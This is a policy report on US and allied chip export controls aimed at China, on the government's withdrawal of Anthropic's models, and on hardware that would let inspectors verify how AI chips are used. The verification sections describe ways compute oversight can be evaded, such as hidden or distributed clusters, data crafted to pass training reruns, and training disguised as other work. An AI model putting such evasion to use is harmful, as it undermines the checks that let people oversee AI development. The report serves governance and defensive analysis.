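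Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had about 15% of the H100's processing power but faster memory, which made it useful for running trained models. The US government began requiring a licence to export it to China in April 2025. By then China had imported almost $18 billion worth, according to Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026).

Several controls didn't last. The government lifted its restrictions on the H20 in July 2025, after three months, though China then restricted imports of the chip. President Biden's administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 to limit chip exports to most of the world and control the weights of some models. The bureau dropped it on 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records.

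Companies on the American blacklist had always been able to buy through subsidiaries that weren't on it. On 29 September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security issued the Affiliates Rule, which immediately extended the controls to any firm at least half owned by listed companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Adopts 50% "Affiliates Rule"* (2025). Ten days later China announced wider controls on rare earths, metals that many industries need. In November, six weeks after the rule took effect, each government suspended its new controls for a year in exchange for the other doing the same, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs.

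In December 2025 President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. In January 2026 a rule capped sales to China at half the number sold to American users (Federal Register, 2026). The chips also had to pass through a testing laboratory in the United States so that the government could collect a 25% tariff. *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) cites an estimate that China could buy just under a million H200s on these terms. Only about 40,000 had arrived by November 2026, according to an estimate in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?* (Grunewald, 2026). This was partly because Beijing made Chinese companies wait months to order and then allowed orders only for certain uses, according to Tom's Hardware.

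### Rented chips and the rule of November 2026

Because these rules governed where chips went and who owned them, a Chinese company could still rent them. For example, a Malaysian firm could install 10,000 chips in a local data centre, and a lab in Beijing could train a model on them over the internet. This was generally legal as long as neither the chips' owner nor its parent company was headquartered in China.

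The government considered the risks of remote access long before it closed this gap. In January 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) proposed making American cloud companies check the identity of foreign customers. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in early August 2026, after the Chinese lab Moonshot released its Kimi K3 model, the bureau was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas. The bureau filed a rule on remote access on 16 November, and it took effect three days later, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

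That was less than four months after the mapping exercise became public, but two years and ten months after the 2024 proposal. Drafting probably wasn't what delayed the rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the bureau to issue it. The rule came days before Trump left to meet Xi in Shenzhen.

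Exporters now need a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre that they know provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". An H100 is rated at about 15,800, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s, far fewer than a leading lab uses to train a model. Linked data centres count as one. Those already serving Chinese customers have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence.

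The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because buyers there might pass the chips on. American companies are exempt if exporters file monthly reports (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

| Gap in the controls | Publicly known | Rule in force | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redesigned chips with slower links | November 2022 | November 2023 | 1 year |
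| The H20 | Early 2024 | April 2025, lifted that July | More than a year |
| Smuggling through other countries | July 2024 | November 2026, for five countries | 2 years 4 months |
| Overseas rental | January 2024 | November 2026 | 2 years 10 months |

Suppliers reacted to the November rule within weeks. According to *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), Nvidia reportedly told its manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, and banks paused loans for related data centres. The paper points out that Chinese companies can still legally build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. The rental rule also applies only if the exporter knows about the Chinese customers, so a company that hides them well may still get its chips.

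### The Dutch and Japanese controls on chipmaking tools

The United States could restrict chip exports on its own, but it needed other countries' help to restrict the machines that make chips. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. ASML and Japan's Nikon also make the older type, which Chinese factories can use to make fairly advanced chips. The October 2022 rule immediately stopped sales by American toolmakers, but their foreign competitors could keep selling.

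The Netherlands had refused to license exports of ASML's best machines to China since 2019. In January 2023 Dutch and Japanese officials reached an understanding with the United States to restrict more equipment. Japan's controls, covering 23 types of equipment, took effect on 23 July 2023, and the Dutch ones followed on 1 September, nearly eleven months after the American rule. ASML could still deliver some of the newly restricted machines until the end of the year under licences it already held.

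Chinese factories used the time to stock up. China's share of ASML's machine sales rose from 8% in the first quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third. Still, eleven months is quick for three governments. They could move that fast because only a handful of companies made the tools and each government already had its own export law.

In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* extended US export controls to more foreign-made tools and to high-bandwidth memory, the stacked memory that feeds data to an AI chip. Huawei had already stockpiled South Korean memory and was still putting it into chips in 2026.

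### How much computing power China got anyway

Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. The Washington think tank CNAS (2025) put the total for 2024 at around 140,000, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch AI later estimated that by the end of 2025 China had received smuggled chips equivalent to 660,000 H100s (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of its computing power.

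Epoch based its estimate of chip smuggling into China on two methods. The first started with indictments and press investigations, which alleged the diversion of chips equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s. Adjusting for false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of black-market sellers in China by the volume each might handle, and gave about 700,000. The methods aren't fully independent, because some of the same chips probably appear in both sets of evidence. The biggest unknown is what share of smuggling gets detected, and Epoch considered rates from 10% to 80%.

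Trade records also suggest large flows. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. Such mismatches are common in trade data, and not all servers contain AI chips, but the average server price on this route in 2026 was high enough to suggest that many did.

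The case of Megaspeed, a Singapore company, shows how hard it is to check compliance with export controls. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips and rented many to Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited it in late 2025 at the US government's request, about 50,000 chips were missing. Nvidia later said it had found substantially all of them in other warehouses, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The United States had the legal power to act but relied on Nvidia, the seller, to count the chips.

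Enforcement has brought large fines, though not always for chips. Fortune (2026) reports that the bureau announced nearly $420 million in penalties and forfeitures over semiconductor smuggling to China in the year to May 2026. Applied Materials, which had shipped chipmaking equipment through a Korean subsidiary, accounted for $252 million of this. The remainder is small compared with the $2.5 billion of servers that prosecutors allege employees of Supermicro, a server maker, diverted.

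Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together make up almost half of China's AI computing power. That is a serious failure, but the controls still had an effect. According to Epoch AI, Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the computing power in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, not counting smuggled chips. Adding Epoch's central estimate of smuggling brings this to roughly 8%.

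Chinese labs have still kept their best models within months of the leading American ones. They may be very good at using scarce chips, and renting chips overseas also helps. Losing those rentals could hurt them more than earlier rules did. The Business Times's *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) cites unnamed sources who say Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to overseas chips.

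### From chips to models

On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department used export law against an American AI company, Anthropic, barring foreigners from using Claude Fable 5, the public version of the company's Mythos 5 model (Brennan Center, 2026). Anthropic withdrew both models, and the department let them return on 1 July.

The government apparently acted because of a report from Amazon that someone could get around the model's safeguards. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls the decision arbitrary, because the government had no formal test or agreed threshold for danger and acted only after the release. The government's dispute with Anthropic also made it hard to tell whether officials were worried about safety or punishing a company they disliked.

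Export law is also hard to apply to a chatbot. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner can count as an export even inside the United States. But a model's future answers don't exist yet, and, as an essay in the Harvard Law Review explains, the bureau had previously held that potential access alone isn't a release of technology. The department could have tried to list the models themselves, but the listing for model weights was part of the Diffusion Rule, which the same administration had dropped a year earlier. The November 2026 rule formally deleted it.

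An executive order from earlier in June took a gentler approach. It told a group led by the National Security Agency to design a framework through which developers would give the government access to new models for up to 30 days before release, according to *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (De Mooy, 2026). Participation is voluntary, and Just Security argues that the president could not have required it without statutory authority. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but did not publish it.

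The order and the withdrawal are hard to separate, because a developer deciding whether to volunteer has seen how quickly the government can remove a model from sale. OpenAI initially limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) therefore describes the result as a licensing system in practice, and the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reaches the same conclusion. If they are right, the United States gained a way to hold back dangerous models within weeks, but companies had no clear right of appeal and, without public criteria, couldn't know in advance how to comply.

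China is also preparing export controls on AI. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed controls on 23 technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use one through a website or app. Technology already public would be exempt. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

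| Measure | Alarm | Start of drafting | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US chip controls | March 2021 | By August 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022 | October 2022 for American exporters, weak abroad |
| Dutch and Japanese tool controls | October 2022 | By January 2023 | January 2023, in outline | July and September 2023 | On entry into force, by each government |
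| US rule on rented chips | January 2024 | By November 2026 | November 2026 | November 2026 | Too early to tell |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | June 2026 | June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | 12 June 2026 | None lasting |
| China's AI export controls | Unclear | By October 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | None yet |

For an export control issued by one government, the agreement date is the date of issue.

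### Do chip controls buy time for oversight?

Supporters of export controls argue that the United States can safely slow its AI development only if China slows down too. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* describes this as the position of Anthropic and many American hawks. On this view, a larger American lead in computing power would let the government test models and negotiate without fear that China will overtake the United States.

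Opponents, including Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, think the controls push China to build its own chips and reduce American influence. Nvidia had 90% of China's AI chip market before the controls, according to Epoch AI, and now has less than 60%. Some of that loss was Beijing's choice, and China was subsidising its chip industry long before 2022. But the ban on Nvidia's best chips gave Huawei customers who would otherwise have bought American chips.

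Huawei's main problem, though, is making enough chips. Epoch AI estimates that it will produce about 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, with the computing power of 880,000 H100s, while Nvidia's output will equal 23 million H100s. Huawei is short of advanced memory, and its manufacturer can't get the best lithography machines. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's own supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's. So chip controls give Huawei a market, but controls on chipmaking tools and memory limit how much it can sell. Epoch expects Huawei's chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

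Rhodium compares loose export controls with strict enforcement. Under loose controls, with Chinese companies renting through American cloud firms, the United States has seven times as much computing power as China in 2027. By 2030 its lead falls to five times if China's chip production grows slowly, or three times if it grows quickly. Under strict enforcement, the lead is twelve times in 2027. By 2030 it rises to seventeen times if Chinese production grows slowly, or falls to five times if it grows quickly.

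Opponents argue, in effect, that strict controls *cause* the fast growth. If so, the American lead in 2030 would be fivefold, the same as under loose controls and slow growth. The controls would have gained the United States a few years but no lasting advantage. That might be enough for a takeoff that ends around 2031, but it would help much less in one that lasts until 2036. Huawei's shortages make such fast growth look unlikely before 2030, so the evidence favours the supporters for the next few years. For the longer term, Wessner (2026) concludes in *Rethinking Export Controls as a Tool in Modern Technology Competition* that controls can delay China but can't secure lasting American leadership.

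The controls' effect on an agreement is less clear. The United States and China agreed on an AI dialogue and an incident channel in September 2026 while the chip controls were in force, so controls don't rule out talks. The United States can also trade controls for concessions, as it did in the rare-earth deal, but a control traded for minerals can't also be traded for limits on AI. Chinese officials could reasonably see a policy designed to keep China behind as a reason to refuse limits on catching up.

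Smuggling is a more practical obstacle. Any agreement to limit computing power would require knowing who has the chips, and hundreds of thousands may now be in China with no accurate record of their owners. Licensing and monthly reports create such records for legal sales, and location checks built into chips might extend them.

Chip export controls also give the government no oversight of the leading AI companies. An American developer needs no export licence to train a dangerous model in the United States on chips it bought legally. If the controls delay China by three years, the United States still has to use that time to build a way to check its own laboratories.

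## Hardware that can verify how AI chips are used

Export rules determine who may receive an AI chip, but governments mostly have to take the owner's word for whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. Engineers have designed devices that would let an outsider check without seeing the owner's models or code. The most thorough of these don't exist yet, and one estimate is that developing and widely deploying them would take six to eight years or more. Governments could start using inspectors and whistleblowers much sooner, but with larger gaps in what they could verify.

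### What an inspector has to establish

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) considers projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. An inspector has to check that declared uses of computing power are as stated. Otherwise a company could submit a harmless model for safety tests and release a different one. The inspector also has to check for large undeclared uses, in both known and hidden data centres.

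Suppose a company declares a data centre with 20,000 chips and reports that it used them throughout June to run a customer-service model. Over June's 720 hours, those chips could provide 14.4 million chip-hours. If power readings suggest that the chips were busy all month, but the declared work needs only 10 million chip-hours, then 4.4 million are unexplained, much like uranium missing from a nuclear plant's accounts. The inspector also has to confirm that the model is the one declared and that it got the test results the company reports, and needs some assurance that the company doesn't have another 20,000 chips it hasn't declared.

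Even perfect checking can't make up for a bad rule, because a model could still be dangerous even if an inspector proved that the company stayed under a limit on training.

### Six layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of verification, so that a cheater would have to get past all of them. Three layers are technical and three rely on people.

The first layer uses security features inside the AI chip. With secure boot, a chip runs only software that carries an approved digital signature. Confidential computing isolates part of the chip so that even its owner can't tamper with the computation there, and the chip can issue a signed statement about what it ran. Chips with both features could keep a trustworthy log of their work, which would give inspectors more information than any other layer. Nvidia's H100 already has versions of these features,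 but Nvidia designed them to protect cloud customers from each other, and they don't protect the chip from an owner who takes it apart.

The second layer is network taps. Chips in a large training run exchange data constantly, and a device on the cables could copy this traffic and compare it with the declared work. Each side would examine the device before installation. Simple taps could be added to existing chips, but a stronger version, the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee (FlexHEG), needs new hardware next to the chip. Aarne and Petrie (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III* as a "guarantee processor" that makes verifiable claims about what the AI chip has done and will do. Researchers still need a reliable way to prove from the traffic that a cluster ran only what its owner claimed.

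The third layer uses analog sensors, such as power meters, which show roughly how hard the chips are working without reading any data. Separately, the company saves snapshots of its model during training, and a small computer cluster that both sides trust reruns parts of the training to check whether the results match. The inspector then adds up the computation that the declared work required and compares it with the total implied by the meters. A company might cheat by designing data to pass the reruns, and estimating how much power a given job should use is also an unsolved problem.

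The other three layers are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. They need little new technology and could start soon, but nobody knows how well they would work. A whistleblower programme depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. The Soviet biological weapons programme, for example, stayed largely hidden until a senior scientist defected. In a takeoff, AI may do most of the research, so fewer people would know enough to report a secret project. Interviewers face the same problem and must also catch staff who lie well. An intelligence agency can work without the other country's consent, but it may be unable to share its evidence.

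Baker and colleagues drew on published research and 18 expert interviews, and found a plausible answer to every technical obstacle they identified. They still expect cheaters could get around the three technical layers until much more research is done. Many of the devices have yet to be built or tested against someone trying to defeat them.

### Which mechanisms are ready

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms as of April 2026. Some appear at more than one level because their basic versions are ready but their secure versions aren't.

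| Readiness | Examples |
|---|---|
| Deployable now | On-site inspection, rough power monitoring, cloud companies' billing records, export controls |
| Near term, needing engineering but no basic research | Location checks by software, a chip registry, identity checks on cloud customers |
| Needs research and development | Meters on the chip, proof of training, FlexHEGs, built-in off-switches |
| Speculative | Training runs that can start only with several governments' cryptographic approval |

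Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms a treaty needs most are the least mature. The mechanisms that are ready mostly suit a government supervising companies on its own territory, where it can demand records and punish companies that falsify them. A treaty between rivals has to work even if a government helps its companies cheat. The main exception is on-site inspection, which is both ready and important for a treaty, but inspectors can't watch every chip all the time.

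High accuracy in tests can also make a method look more ready than it is. Software that monitors power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it on operators who disguise their training as other work.

A meter that counts a chip's operations could take three forms. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters already on Nvidia's chips, but these are also the easiest to manipulate. A FlexHEG would put the meter in one sealed enclosure, which is easier to protect but creates a single point of failure. The third design spreads thousands of tiny security blocks across the chip, and each stops working unless it receives a fresh licence. At about 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million of an H100's 80 billion transistors, or 0.5%. Ansari suspects that each block would need more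 than 40,000 once designers add defences against attackers who extract secret keys by measuring the chip's power use.

The ratings are Ansari's own reading of public research, so companies or intelligence agencies may secretly be further ahead.

### Can rivals trust the same chip?

A government with a specialised laboratory could open an AI chip and edit its circuits. Doing this to thousands of chips would be far too expensive, so the hardware doesn't have to be impossible to break. Ansari argues that it is enough for tampering to leave evidence an inspector can find later, as with the seals nuclear inspectors use.

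A back door added at the design stage or in the factory is more dangerous, because every chip in a production run would have it. China would need assurance that an American-designed security feature doesn't give the United States control of Chinese data centres, and the United States would need the same assurance about Huawei's chips. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) reviews ways to check that a factory has made a chip as designed, and finds that none gives enough protection alone.

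CNAS (2024) contrasts Apple's Secure Enclave, which protects the owner of an iPhone, with the US National Security Agency's Clipper chip, which had a built-in back door for government officials. An off-switch controlled by one country would be much more like the Clipper chip. Designers have suggested requiring several governments to approve its use, but nobody has worked out a detailed system.

### Where the estimate of six to eight years comes from

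Ansari estimates that the most critical mechanisms would take six to eight years or more, with 18 months to four years for development and then four years for the new chips to spread widely enough. Ansari takes the development and spread figures from *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), a CNAS report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers.

The 18 months is a best case, in which leading chip firms work hard to make their existing security features resistant to tampering. In the paper's forecast, some benefits come earlier. Firms could first send a software update that makes an exported chip stop working without a current licence. Chips that show evidence of tampering would come next, and fully tamper-proof ones last.

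The estimate is almost three years old, and there is little sign that the development period has begun. According to Ansari, by April 2026 nobody had manufactured either a FlexHEG or the design with thousands of security blocks, let alone tested one's security by attacking it. If leading firms started in January 2027, the new chips would become widespread between mid-2032 and January 2035. Ansari expects that a few countries will be able to impose such mechanisms only until some point between about 2032 and 2036. If that period ends in about 2032, even the fastest programme would barely finish in time.

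### The Chip Security Act

The US Congress has started with an easier problem, finding out where a chip is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded question and times the reply. Light travels 300 km in a millisecond, and the signal has to go there and back, so a chip that answers within four milliseconds can't be more than 600 km away. A chip supposed to be in Singapore can't pass this test from Beijing. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and run for several years.

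The *Chip Security Act* (2025), a bill introduced in the House of Representatives on 15 May 2025, would require security mechanisms on exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced it in March 2026. That month, the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "potentially infeasible". But according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Nvidia's representatives told Representative Bill Foster, one of the bill's sponsors, that the company could do the tracking. Foster said they never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

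In July, lawmakers moved the bill and two other chip measures closer to inclusion in the annual defence bill, as Chow (2026) reported in *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*. The defence bill nearly always passes. In November, the three measures were still candidates for inclusion in the Senate's version.

The deadlines in the Chip Security Act have grown longer. The first version would have required basic mechanisms within 180 days, according to *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, a blog post comparing two versions of the bill (Rehman, 2026). The committee's version allows a year, as does an amendment text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in June. The Commerce Department would have two years to study stronger mechanisms and another two to require them, though it could decide not to. If the bill became law in December 2026, basic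 mechanisms would be due by December 2027 and stronger ones might not arrive until the end of 2030.

The bill would also let the Commerce Department accept periodic audits in place of electronic location checks. Rehman objects that an owner who expects an audit can move chips before it happens. A bigger limitation for a treaty is that the bill covers only chips in foreign countries, not those in American data centres. It also would check only a chip's location, and a chip that never leaves Singapore could still be used to train a forbidden model.

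| Measure | Alarm | Start of drafting | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US location checks on exported chips | July 2024 | By May 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | None yet |
| Hardware to verify a treaty on AI | September 2026 | Not yet | None | None | None |

The first alarm date is when smuggling through other countries became widely known. The second is when twenty governments called for an institution that could enable verification of AI.

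### How quickly new chips outnumber old ones

Once a mechanism is ready, its spread depends mainly on how fast the world's computing power grows. If today's total is 1 and grows by a factor *g* every year, the total after *n* years is *gⁿ*. If owners never retire a chip, today's chips still supply 1, or a share of *g⁻ⁿ*. If every new chip carries the mechanism, chips with the mechanism supply the remaining share, 1 − *g⁻ⁿ*.

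| Growth in total computing power | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years | After 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles each year (*g* = 2) | 50% | 75% | 87.5% | 94% |
| 50% a year (*g* = 1.5) | 33% | 56% | 70% | 80% |
| 20% a year (*g* = 1.2) | 17% | 31% | 42% | 52% |

Reaching 90% takes 3.3 years if computing power doubles annually, 5.7 years if it grows by 50% and 12.6 years if it grows by 20%. Allowing four years for deployment is therefore reasonable only if chip production keeps growing very quickly.

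Retiring old chips would speed this up, but owners have good reason to keep them while demand is so high. CNAS (2026) reports that an H100, which dates from 2023, costs more to rent now than it did several years ago.

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, use Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide. If total computing power doubles every year for three years and all new chips have the verification mechanism, these older chips will provide only 12.5% of the total. But there will still be 20.2 million of them, nearly ten thousand times as many as DeepSeek used to train its V3 model, and better algorithms will let their owners do more with them each year.

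A treaty could slow the turnover. If governments agreed to stop expanding the world's computing power, *g* would be 1 and the mechanism's share would stay at zero until owners replaced their old chips. So a treaty that freezes AI hardware can't rely on new chips for verification and would have to start with the old ones.

### Retrofits or redesigned chips

Sensors and simple network taps suit old chips because they sit outside the chips. The two governments could examine the devices together, and could build them for security without making them fast at running AI. But these devices provide less information. A power meter can show that a chip was busy, but not what it was doing. Filling this gap by rerunning the chip's work requires a trusted cluster and methods that researchers haven't finished developing.

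A software update is quicker to install than either, but it only reaches chips whose owners accept it. Owners of smuggled chips have little reason to install a location check.

A redesigned chip could give inspectors a much better record of its work, but someone first has to design, manufacture and sell it, and both governments then have to trust the designer. It is probably sensible to use retrofits first and switch to redesigned chips as they spread, because waiting for the redesigned chips would leave nothing in place while they are being developed.

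The draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would require owners to switch off any chips that nobody can check, and inspectors would keep verifying that they were off. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to work as a last resort if all the chips are in monitored buildings, because an operator can cut the power to a whole building from one point. This is cruder than verifying how chips are used, but it needs no new invention. Switching off chips that run services like ChatGPT would be very expensive, so companies have a reason to pay for better verification.

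### What happens when dangerous AI needs fewer chips

Verification depends on inspectors knowing where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten think hidden data centres will be the first part of the problem to become unmanageable. A cluster of 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling equipment that looks odd on a small building. One program for analysing satellite images found every data centre above that size in its sample and missed every smaller one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of coolers as a hospital or hotel, and 100 fit in a shipping container. The draft treaty would monitor even smaller clusters, down to 16.

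Ownership records help with this. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving around a million unaccounted for, but they can't rule out a deliberately hidden data centre with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

A cluster of 10,000 H100s running at 40% of their top speed performs about 3.5 × 10²³ operations a day. It could reach the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in a month, but a training run as large as the one for Grok 4 would take four years. If better algorithms cut the computing power needed to reach a given capability by a factor of three each year, the same cluster could train a model as capable as Grok 4 in 16 months after one year of progress and in about five months after two. Inspectors would have to find ever smaller clusters to enforce the same limit on capability.

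Distributed training causes a related problem. Start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters using computers on several continents, linked by ordinary internet connections. One of these projects exchanged data only every 38 minutes, so there was little traffic to notice. It isn't clear whether the method can work for the largest models. A company could also split a large job among many cloud providers so that each part stays below the reporting limit. Meters on individual chips would handle both cases better than counting data centres, because each chip would record its own work wherever it was.

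New chip factories are a slower threat. Few companies make the most advanced chips or the memory and machines those chips require, so inspectors could track new chips from a small number of sites. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible today. That could change if dangerous AI becomes possible on simpler chips. China's factories are known, but American law can't make Huawei add a security mechanism to its chips, so the Chinese government would have to agree.

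Most of the proposed hardware is also designed to verify training. During a takeoff, a company's most important use of its chips may be to run thousands of copies of a finished model as researchers. Ansari found almost no work on mechanisms for governing chips used in this way. A power meter would show that the chips were busy, but to tell whether the copies were designing a better AI or answering customers, an inspector would need to examine what they wrote. Companies will want to keep that text secret, so the inspection method would have to prevent anyone from copying it.

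## What made some responses fast and others slow

The time from alarm to working oversight has ranged from less than a year to about sixteen years, and many measures have never led to working oversight. The table lists the fastest measures first and those without working oversight last.

| Measure | Alarm | Start of talks or drafting | Agreement | Entry into force | Working oversight | Years from alarm to oversight |
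|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dutch and Japanese chip-tool controls | Oct 2022 | By Jan 2023 | Jan 2023, in outline | Jul and Sep 2023 | Jul and Sep 2023 | Under 1 |
| INPO, the nuclear industry's inspectorate | Mar 1979 | Mid-1979 | Dec 1979 | Not binding | 1980 | About 1 |
| US inspection of accounting firms | Dec 2001 | Feb 2002 | Jul 2002 | Jul 2002 | 2003 | About 1.5 |
| US chip controls | Mar 2021 | By Aug 2022 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022 | Oct 2022, weak abroad | 1.6 |
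| California's SB 53 | Feb 2024 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 | Jan 2026 | Jan 2026, partial | 1.9 |
| US audits of internal controls | Dec 2001 | Feb 2002 | Jul 2002 | Jul 2002 | Early 2005 | About 3 |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Nov 2022 | By Dec 2022 | May 2024 | Aug 2024 | Aug 2026 | 3.7 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol | 1991 | 1993 | May 1997 | From Dec 1997 | From 1998 | About 7 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | Feb 2020 | By Apr 2021 | May 2024 | Aug 2024 | Dec 2027 at the earliest | At least 7.8 |
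| IAEA and first safeguards | Dec 1953 | Mar 1954 | Oct 1956 | Jul 1957 | 1962 | More than 8 |
| Intermediate-range missile treaty | Dec 1979 | Nov 1981 | Dec 1987 | Jun 1988 | Jul 1988 | 8.6 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | May 1954 | Oct 1958 | Aug 1963 | Oct 1963 | Oct 1963, own detectors | 9.4 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Dec 1961 | 1965 | Jul 1968 | Mar 1970 | 1972 to 1978 | 10 to 16 |
| Montreal Protocol | 1977 | Dec 1986 | Sep 1987 | Jan 1989 | 1990, governments' own figures | About 13 |
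| Chemical Weapons Convention | Mar 1984 | Mar 1980 | Jan 1993 | Apr 1997 | Jun 1997 | About 13 |
| Baruch Plan | Nov 1945 | Jun 1946 | None | None | None | – |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Aug 1968 | Jul 1969 | Apr 1972 | Mar 1975 | None | – |
| Vienna Convention on ozone | 1977 | Jan 1982 | Mar 1985 | Sep 1988 | None of its own | – |
| Biological inspection protocol | 1991 | Jan 1995 | None | None | None | – |
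| Mine Ban Treaty | Dec 1993 | Oct 1996 | Dec 1997 | Mar 1999 | None | – |
| Convention on Cluster Munitions | Aug 2006 | Feb 2007 | Dec 2008 | Aug 2010 | None | – |
| Council of Europe AI convention | Sep 2019 | 2022 | Sep 2024 | Not yet | None | – |
| US rule on rented chips | Jan 2024 | By Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | Nov 2026 | Too early to tell | – |
| US location checks on chips | Jul 2024 | By May 2025 | Not yet | Not yet | None yet | – |
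| New York's RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 | Jan 2027 (due) | None yet | – |
| US–China channel for AI incidents | May 2026 | By Sep 2026 | Sep 2026, in outline | No date | None planned | – |
| Withdrawal of Anthropic's models | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | Jun 2026 | None lasting | – |
| White House accord | Jul 2026 | By Sep 2026 | Sep 2026 | Not binding | None yet | – |
| UN framework on AI risks | Sep 2026 | Not yet | None | None | None | – |
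| Hardware to verify an AI treaty | Sep 2026 | Not yet | None | None | None | – |
| China's AI export controls | Unclear | By Oct 2026 | Not yet | Not yet | None yet | – |

Seven measures reached working oversight in under four years, and none was a treaty. The quickest international inspections, under the Additional Protocol, took about seven years even though the inspectorate already existed. The oversight also varies in strength. The ozone committee relies on figures from governments, while the EU's AI Office can demand a company's model and test it.

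### An estimate of four years for an AI agreement

Larger collections of agreements suggest shorter times, partly because most of them measure only the time until signature. In 2023 Oliver Guest, of the think tank Rethink Priorities, used five groups of past agreements to estimate how long the United States and China would take to agree on rules for training dangerous AI models, weighting each group by how relevant it seemed.

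| Group of agreements | Period timed | Mean (years) | Weight | Mean × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet and US–Russian nuclear arms control | Start of talks to signature | 3.4 | 10% | 0.34 |
| First agreements on key categories of nuclear weapons | Start of talks to signature | 3.9 | 20% | 0.78 |
| Richer countries' safeguards agreements with the IAEA | Joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty to entry into force | 9.4 | 20% | 1.88 |
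| Multilateral agreements since 1945 | First written proposal to signature | 2.9 | 20% | 0.58 |
| Those on security that a great power proposed | First written proposal to signature | 3.2 | 30% | 0.96 |

The last column adds up to a weighted mean of 4.54 years. Without the safeguards agreements, the mean would be 3.3 years. They are the only group that includes the time between signature and entry into force. The last two groups come from data on 168 agreements collected by Simonelli (2011), in *Bargaining over International Multilateral Agreements*.

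Guest's final estimate was four years from the alarm to a signed deal, with a 90% interval of two to eight years. Guest set the estimate a little below the historical mean because frightened leaders would probably negotiate faster, but noted that governments might delay a final deal while they learned which safety measures worked.

The estimate assumes that both governments negotiate seriously and would eventually succeed. Guest put the chance of that at about 40%, even after an alarm in both countries and a strong push by campaigners. If four years is the median, the chance of a signed agreement within four years of the alarm is half of that, or about 20%.

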